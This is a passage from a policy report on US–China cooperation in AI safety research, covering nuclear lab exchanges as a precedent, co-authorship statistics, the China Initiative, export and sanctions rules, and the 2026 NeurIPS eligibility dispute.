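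All five Republicans and four Democrats on the committee approved the Cox Report, and a declassified version came out in May 1999. It accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads (Arms Control Today, *Cox Report Overview*). It also charged that the exchanges gave Chinese visitors a chance to target American weapons scientists. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country (Arms Control Association).

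There was good evidence of espionage. A review panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons program. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. But this doesn't show that the information came from the exchanges. The CIA received the W-88 document before the exchange program's first workshops, though long after the first Chinese visits. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) quotes an earlier finding by Jeremiah's committee that nobody could determine how much China owed to spying, to contacts with scientists, to published material or to its own work.

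Marco Di Capua, a physicist at Livermore, objected in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) that the laboratories had recognized the risk of leaks from the start and taken steps to control it. The committee did not discuss this. It fairly complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against their benefits, but Panofsky pointed out in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not done so either. When the accusations came, the program's supporters had no such assessment to use in its defense.

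Jeremiah's panel advised the government to assess the scientific contacts separately because they might improve safety. Congress and US agencies discouraged contact instead, and China broke off relations with the American laboratories. When the Bush administration tried to revive the program a few years later, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research said the US government would first have to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial". Hecker learned that the Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, because people in China, even their own friends and relatives, believed their achievements were stolen.

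Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive materials, and in 2016 they opened a joint training center for nuclear security outside the city. NTI, an American nonprofit, says rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026.

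### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI safety methods resemble an early PAL. A developer can put a separate program between the user and the model to block dangerous requests, and can explain how it works to a rival without revealing how the model was trained. Other methods are more like one-point safety. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the same process makes the model both safe and useful, and detailed advice about it may give away training data and techniques. By Ding's reasoning, rivals should find the first kind much easier to share.

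Even a safety method that is easy to share can have commercial value. A bank, for example, may choose the AI model that is harder to misuse. The American and Soviet weapons laboratories had secrets to protect, but they did not compete for customers.

They also answered to their governments. A single letter could authorize the exchanges with China, and political decisions could end nearly all of them at once. AI companies and universities can publish much of their safety research without asking permission, so one scandal would be less likely to stop all cooperation. But Washington and Beijing can't promise each other a company's help as easily as Reagan and Gorbachev could promise a nuclear test.

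The vault near Beijing has no good equivalent for open-weight models. Guards and accounting software work for plutonium because it is scarce and hard to make, but once a company has put a model's weights online, it can no longer secure them. The comparison fits closed models better. American and Chinese labs could in principle compare ways of keeping criminals from stealing their models, though this would also teach each country's labs how to keep out the other country's spies.

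The US was also far ahead in the nuclear cases. It had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45, so it could teach China a good deal and still keep its lead. American AI developers lead by much less, which makes any help to a rival riskier for them. The smaller gap also means Chinese researchers have more to offer in return than Chinese weapons scientists had in the 1990s.

None of these cases can show that sharing prevented an accident, because no country, with or without help, has ever had an accidental nuclear explosion. The best evidence of a benefit is indirect. Hecker found security at a civilian institute in Beijing lax or absent in 1994 and saw it improve greatly over some 40 visits to China. He gives cooperation much of the credit, but China was also growing richer and working with the International Atomic Energy Agency. He is less sure how much the weapons sites benefited,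 which American laboratory scientists could no longer visit.

Hecker also thinks Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories did research more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. Reviews of classified information would miss the loss of this kind of knowledge. Much of it came from open publications and from scientists who had trained in the West, so stopping the exchanges did not keep it from China. Researchers who visit an AI lab to work on safety could likewise learn how it chooses and runs its experiments, even if nobody shows them a model.

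## Counts and surveys: how much academics work together and what discourages them

Unlike nuclear weapons scientists, who needed their governments' permission to meet, university researchers in AI usually choose their own co-authors. Their joint papers are public, so academic cooperation is the easiest kind to count. The counts seem to conflict, with some showing that China and the US are each other's closest partners in AI research and others that the two have been drifting apart for years.

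### Joint papers on AI in general

Chinese and American researchers published 64,325 AI papers together between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as British and American researchers did. The figure comes from a database cited in *AI entanglements*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. Digital Science, a company that runs a large research database, looked at papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the US, the UK and the EU, as Ellis reported in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025).

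These totals combine years of growth with a recent decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, an index of scholarly literature. They describe four phases: Western leadership until 2009, China's rise as a second center by 2016, a peak of collaboration amid political strain from 2017 to 2021, and a split into rival networks since 2022. Marina Zhang told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, in April 2026 that partnership between the US and China peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has declined in recent years.

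Others had noticed the 2019 peak much earlier. While Joe Biden was president, Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported a slight decline since 2019, but Ray Perrault, who helped direct the institute's yearly AI Index, could not tell whether the decline was real or due to late data. Zhang's data run to 2025, so late entries can no longer explain the whole decline. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that joint US–China papers on AI rose about 3% in 2021, while joint papers across all fields fell 5%. This small rise over 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is compatible with a peak in 2019.

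Conference papers give a more current picture, because AI researchers often publish at conferences first. In January 2026, WIRED analyzed the papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences. It found 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. KrASIA reported that the 2025 meeting accepted 5,290 papers, so the share of joint papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7% even though their number rose. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

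A separate analysis by AI World, a project that maps AI research, found that researchers at American and Chinese institutions wrote a large share of the papers at the 2025 conference. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to country, far more than 3% of papers would have had authors from institutions in both countries.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, made this kind of comparison for nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they generated random versions of the world's co-author network in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and joint papers. They measured how far the real number of joint papers between two countries was above or below the number in these random networks. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but the number fell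 further below this baseline. They also cited each other less than the baseline predicted.

The gap has been widening since about 2000, long before either government treated AI as a strategic technology, so politics is probably not the only cause. Gallo and colleagues also found that the countries that publish the most AI research are mostly diverging from one another, including the biggest producers inside the EU. Fear of spying by foreign students would not explain a divergence between countries like Germany and France. Researchers in a large country may find more of the partners they need at home.

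European work with China seems at first to contradict these findings. MERICS found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one in Europe, which here includes Norway and Switzerland. British researchers took part in about 47% of them and German ones in about 12%. Joint work grew quickly as a share of European output:

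| Share of AI papers | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| European papers with a Chinese co-author | about 5% | about 10% |
| British papers with a Chinese co-author | 11% | 21% |
| Chinese papers in English with a European co-author | 6% | 8% |

Over a longer period, however, Gallo and colleagues found Britain and Germany moving away from China and toward the US. The two results are compatible because China's output grew so fast. As a simplified example, suppose British researchers write 1,000 international papers a year and 10% of the potential partners abroad are Chinese. Choosing partners at random would produce about 100 British–Chinese papers. If the Chinese share later grew to 30%, random choice would produce about 300. If the actual number doubled from 100 to 200 over the same period, it would still have fallen from the expected level to two-thirds of it.

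Canada differs from both Britain and the US. Along with France, Italy and the Netherlands, it has drawn closer to both China and the US by Gallo's measure. Research groups in these countries could help keep Chinese and American safety researchers in contact, since they can often work with each side when the two find it hard to work together.

A joint paper also seems to matter more in a country that publishes fewer papers. Chinese researchers published 42,524 AI articles in 2022 and American researchers 12,642, according to NCSES (2024), the US government's science statistics center. A thousand joint papers would have been about 8% of the American total but little more than 2% of the Chinese total, so American universities would notice an end to cooperation much more than Chinese ones would. The true imbalance is probably greater because, according to MERICS, about 80% of the AI papers that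 Chinese researchers wrote in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, and most of these had no foreign co-author.

### Joint papers on AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that only about 2% of AI research is on safety. The total amount of collaboration in AI could therefore rise or fall even if safety researchers worked together as much as before.

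The clearest evidence on safety is a chart by Bucknall and colleagues that shows, for each year, the number of safety papers with at least one American author and the percentage of those with co-authors from other countries. China overtook the UK as the largest source of foreign co-authors in 2017 and stayed ahead after the 2019 peak, through 2022, the last year with complete data. China also became American researchers' leading foreign partner in AI generally. However, a large majority of the safety papers had no foreign co-author.

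The chart counts a paper once for each foreign country involved, so a paper by researchers in Berkeley, Oxford and Beijing counts for both the UK and China. Adding up the percentages therefore doesn't give the share of papers with any foreign co-author. A paper by a large team with one Chinese member also counts as much as one by two equal partners.

Counts of Chinese AI safety research depend heavily on what is counted as "safety". The Emerging Technology Observatory finds 6,772 safety articles with an author at a Chinese institution for 2019 to 2024, or about 94 a month. Concordia AI (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024. Because Chinese output grew several times over between 2019 and 2024, the gap for 2024 alone must be wider than these averages suggest.

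The Observatory trained a machine-learning model to recognize safety articles, using a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns. It warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong articles. Concordia AI counted only papers on large models or AI models for science that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It left out much relevant work on smaller models, and also work on protecting data and computers from attack. Safety research is hard to delimit partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese laboratory for AI *anquan* may study AI agents that escape human control, password theft or both.

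The broad count also differs between editions. An earlier edition counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30% of them (about 13,500) with American authors. The edition for 2019 to 2024 counted 11,829 American articles, or 21% of the total. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. The Observatory probably changed its classifier or its data between editions, so the drop from 30% to 21% does not show an American retreat from safety research.

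In the newest figures, Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts vary with conference deadlines, but if Concordia AI kept roughly the same criteria, monthly output has nearly quadrupled since early 2024. Western researchers therefore have many more potential Chinese partners in this field than they did two years ago. It is unknown whether they are working with them, because Concordia's count includes papers with no foreign author.

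*Whose fairness?* (2026) counts joint papers in a neighboring field, research on bias in AI, most of which falls outside safety as this report uses the word. The US's most frequent partners were the UK, with 29 joint papers, Canada with 17, Germany with 14 and China with 13. Researchers in China and Germany each wrote 60 of the papers on bias, and about 22% of the Chinese papers had an American co-author, against 23% of the German ones. In this field, Americans therefore work with China about as readily as with Germany, an ally that produces as many papers. The British figure is 37%, perhaps because of the shared language.

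The same reasoning may apply to safety. By the official US count, Chinese researchers publish more than three times as many AI articles as Americans, but by the Observatory's count they publish little more than half as many safety articles. If there are few joint safety papers, a shortage of Chinese safety researchers could be part of the reason. Concordia's figures suggest the shortage is easing.

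No one seems to have published a count of joint US–China safety papers for 2025 or 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory has the data for one, since its cross-border figures have a separate category for AI safety, but its *Documentation* lists several gaps. Recent years are incomplete, and the sources miss many publications in Chinese. The data also leave out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, to avoid mistaking errors for cooperation. That rule makes little difference to the US and China in AI as a whole, but in a field as small as safety it could hide China's work with most EU countries.

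### What a joint paper measures

Nearly all these counts are based on the authors' institutions, not their nationalities. A paper by two Chinese citizens, one at Stanford and one at Tsinghua, therefore counts as international, while a paper by an American and a Chinese colleague at the same California university counts as purely American. MERICS thinks many of the "European" authors in its data are Chinese students and young researchers working in Europe.

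Companies can also be hard to classify as Chinese or Western. Concordia AI's list of leading Chinese safety groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. It also includes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, although the ByteDance researchers who did the safety work were based in the US. Each group would count as Chinese or American depending on whether the count went by location or by employer.

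A researcher with posts in both countries can produce a joint paper alone. Scientific American reported that, according to an analysis for *Nature*, the number of researchers with both an American and a Chinese affiliation on their papers fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. Some of them may have given up one post but kept working with the same colleagues, in which case the count would exaggerate the loss of cooperation.

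Joint papers depend heavily on individual researchers. Most of those in the MERICS data involved no formal partnership between institutions, and an interviewee told the think tank that research groups and individuals drive the work. The number of joint papers also varies widely between institutions. Of 527 German institutions with Chinese co-authors, 370 had fewer than ten joint papers, while the Technical University of Munich had 1,348.

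About half the European–Chinese papers named a funder, and 80% of those had Chinese funding, mostly from government programs. That suggests the Chinese government expected to benefit, which is one reason Western officials worry. Another is that 16,386 of the 36,951 papers had co-authors at Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with. Many of these papers deal with medicine or the environment, but for one 2022 paper, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, which is a step toward automated targeting.

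A published paper doesn't show what its authors withheld. A Chinese and a British professor may write together about watermarks for AI-generated text without knowing how any company protects its best model. Researchers also learn a great deal from each other without writing together, by reading each other's papers and downloading each other's models. WIRED found American authors at NeurIPS using Alibaba's Qwen models and Chinese authors using Meta's Llama. Such exchange may matter more for safety than co-authorship, because a Chinese developer can adopt an American method straight from the paper.

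Co-authorship shows that people trusted each other enough to spend months on a common problem. Concordia AI describes one case in which an international team, including a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, studied what could go wrong when AI agents do science and suggested safeguards. As with the visits between weapons laboratories, the members will have learned some things that are not in the paper.

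### The China Initiative and its effects

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors soon pursued university scientists as well. In many of these cases, they charged scientists with hiding from a university or federal funder that they held a Chinese post or grant, rather than with spying.

The best-known China Initiative cases had different outcomes. In September 2021, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. That December, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal authorities about his ties to a Chinese recruitment program. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. The Justice Department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the official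 who announced the decision, said he had found no racial bias, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear an investigation or harm to their careers. To test whether the program had this effect, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, mostly in the program's last months. In the results, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, about 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the US. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Participation was voluntary, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, which would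 make these percentages too high.

Scientists who think about leaving may not go, so Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on more than two million papers to trace scientists' actual moves. They found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists had moved from the US to China. The timing is consistent with the China Initiative having contributed, but China was also offering better laboratories and higher pay in those years.

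The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own investigations of foreign ties in 2018. Using publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 scientists, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the investigations with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the group with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the other group, most clearly when the researchers accounted for the papers' influence. The gap was wider in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on cooperation with China.

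This comparison is stronger evidence than the survey because both groups worked internationally and went through the pandemic. But China closed its borders for longer than most countries, so American scientists with Chinese partners may have lost more work to travel bans than those with partners in, say, Germany.

Robert Flynn and colleagues (2024) found that between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the US, and that those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterward. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Flynn and colleagues also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the US by 2–6%.

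All three studies describe the past, and they cover science in general or medicine. None covers AI safety separately, where researchers need no pathogen samples and seldom depend on the NIH. An AI researcher can also work with someone in Beijing over the internet for as long as both are willing. Fear of prosecution may extend to other fields more easily than the effects of one funder's rules, so the results by Xie and colleagues probably apply to AI safety better than those by Jia and colleagues.

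The timing of the decline suggests that the China Initiative was not its only cause. In science as a whole, collaboration between the US and China peaked in 2017, a year before the program began, and by 2023 it had fallen more than any other country's in the analysis that Scientific American describes. Zhang thinks the pandemic made an existing decline worse. Collaboration in a group of "critical technologies" peaked in 2019, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks research in them. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), published in the institute's own outlet, The Strategist, takes the fall as a sign that policies to protect research are having an effect. They may well be, but collaboration would fall whether they stopped risky projects or frightened people away from harmless ones.

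### What researchers report now

The most recent evidence on AI comes from a handful of interviews. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who helped run NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China in April 2026 of personally observing "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. Ren said the chilling effect was real and that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

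That seems at odds with the 141 joint papers at the conference Ren had just helped to run, but both may be true. It is easy to miss 141 papers among more than five thousand, and some come from people who moved between the countries in the middle of a project. A paper published in late 2025 may also come from a partnership that began in 2022, while no database records a professor declining an invitation today. If Ren is right about the mood, the counts for 2027 and 2028 should reflect it.

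A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that his research is in the public domain, so he has few secrets to protect, but he is still very careful with colleagues in China because contact might draw unwanted scrutiny. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. He also finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Other American scientists mentioned visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, four years after it ended.

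Student recruitment may matter more than talks. Joint papers grow mostly out of personal ties, so a Chinese student who takes a doctorate in California today is likely to co-author papers with an American professor for decades. The number of Chinese students in the US has fallen steadily in recent years, as Chen notes in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (2026). Even if both governments began encouraging safety researchers to work together, fewer of them would already know each other. This would be slow to reverse, because training new researchers takes about as long as the decline did.

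Chinese researchers also worry about their careers. In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly appeared to bar institutions under US sanctions, and an influential Chinese scientific association responded that it would not count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements. The organizers apologized and reversed the rule within days, but the association did not change its position. A Chinese scientist who had helped select papers for NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt them later. Another scientist was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies with different constraints. This pressure from Chinese institutions discouraged researchers from publishing where Western researchers were most likely to read their work.

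A reporter chose these few interviewees during a dispute, and several are anonymous, so the interviews can't show how common such fears are. No one in the article spoke about safety research in particular. Safety researchers might worry less than other AI researchers because both governments have endorsed talks on AI risks, or more because tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons come close to military secrets.

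No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers in both China and the West whether they would share safety work with the other side. A useful survey would have to ask about specific kinds of work, because a researcher might gladly share a method for making a model refuse dangerous requests, hesitate to share a test of its hacking skills, and refuse to share the prompts that defeat its safeguards. It should also ask whether the researcher has turned down a specific project in the past year, and why, because general questions about fear can't separate people who changed their plans from people who only worried. Honest answers would be hard to get in both places, since a scientist who is afraid of scrutiny may not tell a stranger about contacts abroad.

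Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have called for continuous dialogue and clearly defined boundaries between security and development, Chen reports. Clear boundaries would address the overreaction the American professor described. People overreact because they cannot tell where the limit is, so a government could regain some harmless cooperation by stating precisely what it forbids, without permitting anything new. This would help less with researchers who know the rules but fear that an investigator or a promotion committee will ignore them.

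## Legal limits, and the NeurIPS dispute of 2026

No American law generally forbids a professor from doing AI safety research with a colleague in China. The restrictions apply to particular organizations and particular kinds of knowledge, and several agencies administer them under different statutes, which makes them easy to confuse. In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS mixed them up, and for four days the conference seemed closed to Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organizations.

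### American rules

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the strictest list. It names "Specially Designated Nationals", or SDNs, for reasons such as terrorism, drug trafficking, weapons programs and hacking. Americans must freeze SDNs' property and may not do business with them or provide them with services. The ban extends to any company at least half owned by SDNs. Some Chinese firms are SDNs, including Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company that the Treasury added in January 2025 over its links to hackers. OFAC can fine people who did not know they were breaking the rules, so lawyers have a reason to advise more caution than the law requires.

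The same office keeps weaker lists. One names Chinese military-industrial companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and its only effect is to bar Americans from trading their securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, points out that this restriction does not cover academic services.

Sanctions law exempts information, but OFAC applies the exemption only to finished works, not to help in making them. It therefore once ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, but reversed the ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. No court has decided whether reviewing an SDN's paper counts as a forbidden service. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences, though *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*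 notes that the conditions were narrow.

Under the Commerce Department's Entity List, by contrast, anyone who wants to send a listed organization goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a license, which Commerce often refuses. Huawei, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology are on the list. In 2025 Commerce added Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

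An American may still write a paper for publication with someone at a listed university, because the export rules do not cover published research. In 2019, after the Commerce Department listed Huawei, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional society, barred the company's staff from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban after Commerce explained that the rules did not cover peer review.

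The Commerce Department also controls the sharing of knowledge. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese citizen unpublished details of a controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not apply to Chinese citizens who are permanent residents of the US.

These controls do not cover most university research. They exclude published information, including a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign co-author or a conference with the intention of publishing it. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for reasons of commercial secrecy or national security. A company that supplies confidential information may check a draft to make sure it reveals none of that information, but the researchers lose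 the exemption if the company can suppress their findings.

This exemption has two limits that matter for AI safety. It covers a project's results but not controlled technology that someone shares so that the project can begin. It is also part of the Commerce Department's regulations and gives no protection against the Treasury's, so writing a paper with an SDN can be illegal even if the paper is fundamental research.

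Funders mostly ask for disclosure. Applicants for federal grants must report foreign posts and foreign support, including support in kind, such as a visiting student paid by a Chinese university. As many China Initiative cases showed, a professor can get into serious trouble for not disclosing something legal. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars members of what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programs from federal research funding. The act generally leaves researchers free to publish and to attend international conferences on subjects the government doesn't control.

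### Rules in Britain, the EU and Canada

British and EU export law also exempts published information, but its research exemption is narrower. It covers only "basic scientific research", which seeks knowledge of fundamental principles and has no particular practical aim. A test of whether a filter stops people from getting help with a cyberattack has a practical aim, so a team in London or Munich cannot rely on the exemption. Researchers need the exemption only if the knowledge is on the control list or would serve a military or weapons program, and most safety research meets neither condition.

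Britain also requires Chinese citizens to get a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa to do research in sensitive subjects, including much of computer science. Ministers can block technology transfers under the National Security and Investment Act, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Universities can consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about doubtful cases before they sign an agreement.

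EU countries share a regulation on exports with both civilian and military uses, while research security is mainly up to national governments and universities. In May 2024 the EU's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that universities weigh the partner, the partner's country and the subject. It names no country. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, likewise asks applicants to assess the risks of each project and does not rule out cooperation with any country in advance. The German export office, BAFA, decides on licenses and publishes a handbook for universities.

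Canada is stricter about some partners. Since 2024, its federal funders have refused grants for work that advances sensitive technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with one of about a hundred named institutions, most of them Chinese. The rule applies only to federal grants, so a Canadian professor can still work with such a partner without one.

### Chinese rules

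Chinese rules also exempt some research data. Since March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China has let data from academic cooperation leave the country without a filing if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Researchers may assume their data is not "important" unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is. Small amounts of personal information can also leave freely, but large amounts, and especially sensitive details such as medical records, require a standard contract, a certification or a government security assessment.

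State secrets are a harder problem because the category is broad and officials can decide what it includes. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers science and technology. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets. Passing on a state secret without permission is a crime. A Chinese professor will usually want the university to clear a paper before it goes abroad. If the government funded the work and a foreign journal asks for the data, the professor must first deposit the data with the university.

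China also has a catalogue of technologies that cannot be exported or that need an export license. In 2020 the government added several kinds of AI, including technology for personalized content recommendations and for understanding spoken commands. The rules count technical cooperation as a form of export, so a joint project could require a license even if nobody sells anything. A new way to filter dangerous requests would probably not be on the list, but the system it is part of might contain technology that is.

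It may be harder for people to leave China than for data to leave. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and China's exit law lets the authorities stop any citizen whose departure they think could endanger national security. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US. Reuters reported that in March 2026 China barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. No published rule covers AI researchers as a group, so they cannot easily know in advance whether an invitation will cause difficulties.

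### One project, step by step

Suppose a university in California and one in Shanghai want to test the safeguards against misuse on a model that an American company has not yet released. They would disguise harmful requests in various ways and count how many get through.

| Step | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss published papers and design a test to publish | Free, unless the partner is an SDN | Free, unless it involves state secrets |
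| Apply for a grant | Disclose foreign support | Follow the funder's and university's own rules |
| Send requests to the model on the company's servers | Company's permission; usually no license | Free if the data are neither personal nor "important" |
| Share unpublished code for the safeguards | License check; license needed if the partner is on the Entity List | Check the export catalogue before sending code back |
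| Hand over the model's weights | License check, and the company's consent | No export from China |
| Test with unpublished knowledge about weapons | License usually needed, refusal likely | Barred if it is a state secret |
| Publish the results | Free | Secrecy review |

The Californians first check whether the Shanghai university, the laboratory or anyone paying for it is on the Treasury's or the Commerce Department's lists. They have to repeat the check during the project, because both departments change their lists many times a year.

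Next they need access to the model. Commerce has generally treated using software on someone else's server as a service, not an export of the software. The Shanghai team could therefore query the model over the internet without receiving a copy, although Commerce has been tightening its rules on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips remotely. The company is a bigger obstacle, since the leading American labs restrict access from China even when the law allows it.

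The contract with the company can cost the results their legal exemption as fundamental research. They keep it if the company may only check the draft for its own secrets, but lose it if the company can veto findings. Safety researchers can lose the exemption even without a company, because they often withhold the most effective attacks on a model so that criminals cannot use them, and a result they decide to keep private is no longer exempt. They could probably still send it to an ordinary Chinese university without a license, since few controls cover this kind of knowledge, but not to one on the Entity List. The law therefore makes it harder to share findings that a responsible researcher would show only to colleagues than findings that are safe to publish.

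In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to send China the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, which outsiders may never see. So nobody can tell from the published regulations alone whether a company may send a particular model's weights to China, and the company would almost certainly refuse to send them anyway. If a Chinese doctoral student in California works with the weights or unpublished code, the university has to make the same check as if it were sending them to China.

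The team can avoid most of this by developing its tests on an open-weight model, which counts as published. Each side can then run the finished tests at home on models it already has access to, and the two sides need to exchange only a paper and their scores, not models. This is more coordination than collaboration, and neither side can check the other's scores, but it could begin under the present rules.

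If the unreleased model is Chinese, the American checks become lighter and the Chinese ones heavier. The developer would be sending the weights out of China, so it would have to consult the export catalogue. China's main rules on generative AI would not apply, because they cover services offered to the public, not research.

### The NeurIPS handbook

The last step for a joint paper is usually getting it accepted at a conference. AI conferences review and publish papers much as journals do in other fields.

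On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS Foundation, a California nonprofit, published the handbook for its December conference. In the original passage, reproduced in *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the foundation wrote that American law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", and that it could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers both the SDN list and less restrictive lists. A researcher who searched for "Huawei" would have found an entry and could easily have concluded that Huawei's researchers were barred. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

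The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on March 25. It demanded equal rights for all institutions to submit papers, and called on all Chinese computer scientists not to submit to NeurIPS or review for it. The federation said it would remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not promptly correct its mistake, according to Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026).

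Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, joined in. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST announced that it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 and spend the money on domestic conferences, or on international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It would also stop accepting papers from the conference as representative achievements in applications for its projects. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST accused the organizers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

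NeurIPS reversed itself later the same day, and its apology is still on the website for the *2026 Conference*. The organizers wrote that they had linked to a tool covering a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They said they had never intended to go beyond their legal obligations, and that their corrected policy matched that of the IEEE and of NeurIPS in earlier years.

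Baptista, who covered the reversal for Reuters, noted that it came soon after CAST's announcement. Chinese pressure probably made the correction more urgent, but NeurIPS also faced pressure from others. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had announced the day before that she would not review for the conference, The Transmitter reported, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive". An organization that had linked to the wrong page by mistake would also have wanted to fix it within days, so the speed of the reversal does not show whether NeurIPS gave in to pressure or corrected an error.

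### The list that applies

Under NeurIPS's current *Institutional Eligibility* page, the foundation cannot accept papers from SDNs, or from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It will consider papers from institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. The 2026 handbook now only links to separate guidelines.

Therefore only the SDN list, and not the list of military-industrial companies or the Commerce Department's Entity List, prevents researchers from submitting papers. Researchers from Huawei or the Harbin Institute of Technology may submit unless their employers are added to the SDN list. These rules are easy to confuse, and even the corrected page places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

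The meaning of "affiliated" is less clear. A professor whose laboratory receives money from an SDN, or who advises one for a few days a year, cannot tell from the page whether a paper is eligible. NeurIPS could in principle ask OFAC for a license to review such papers. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organizers should at least disclose whether they had tried.

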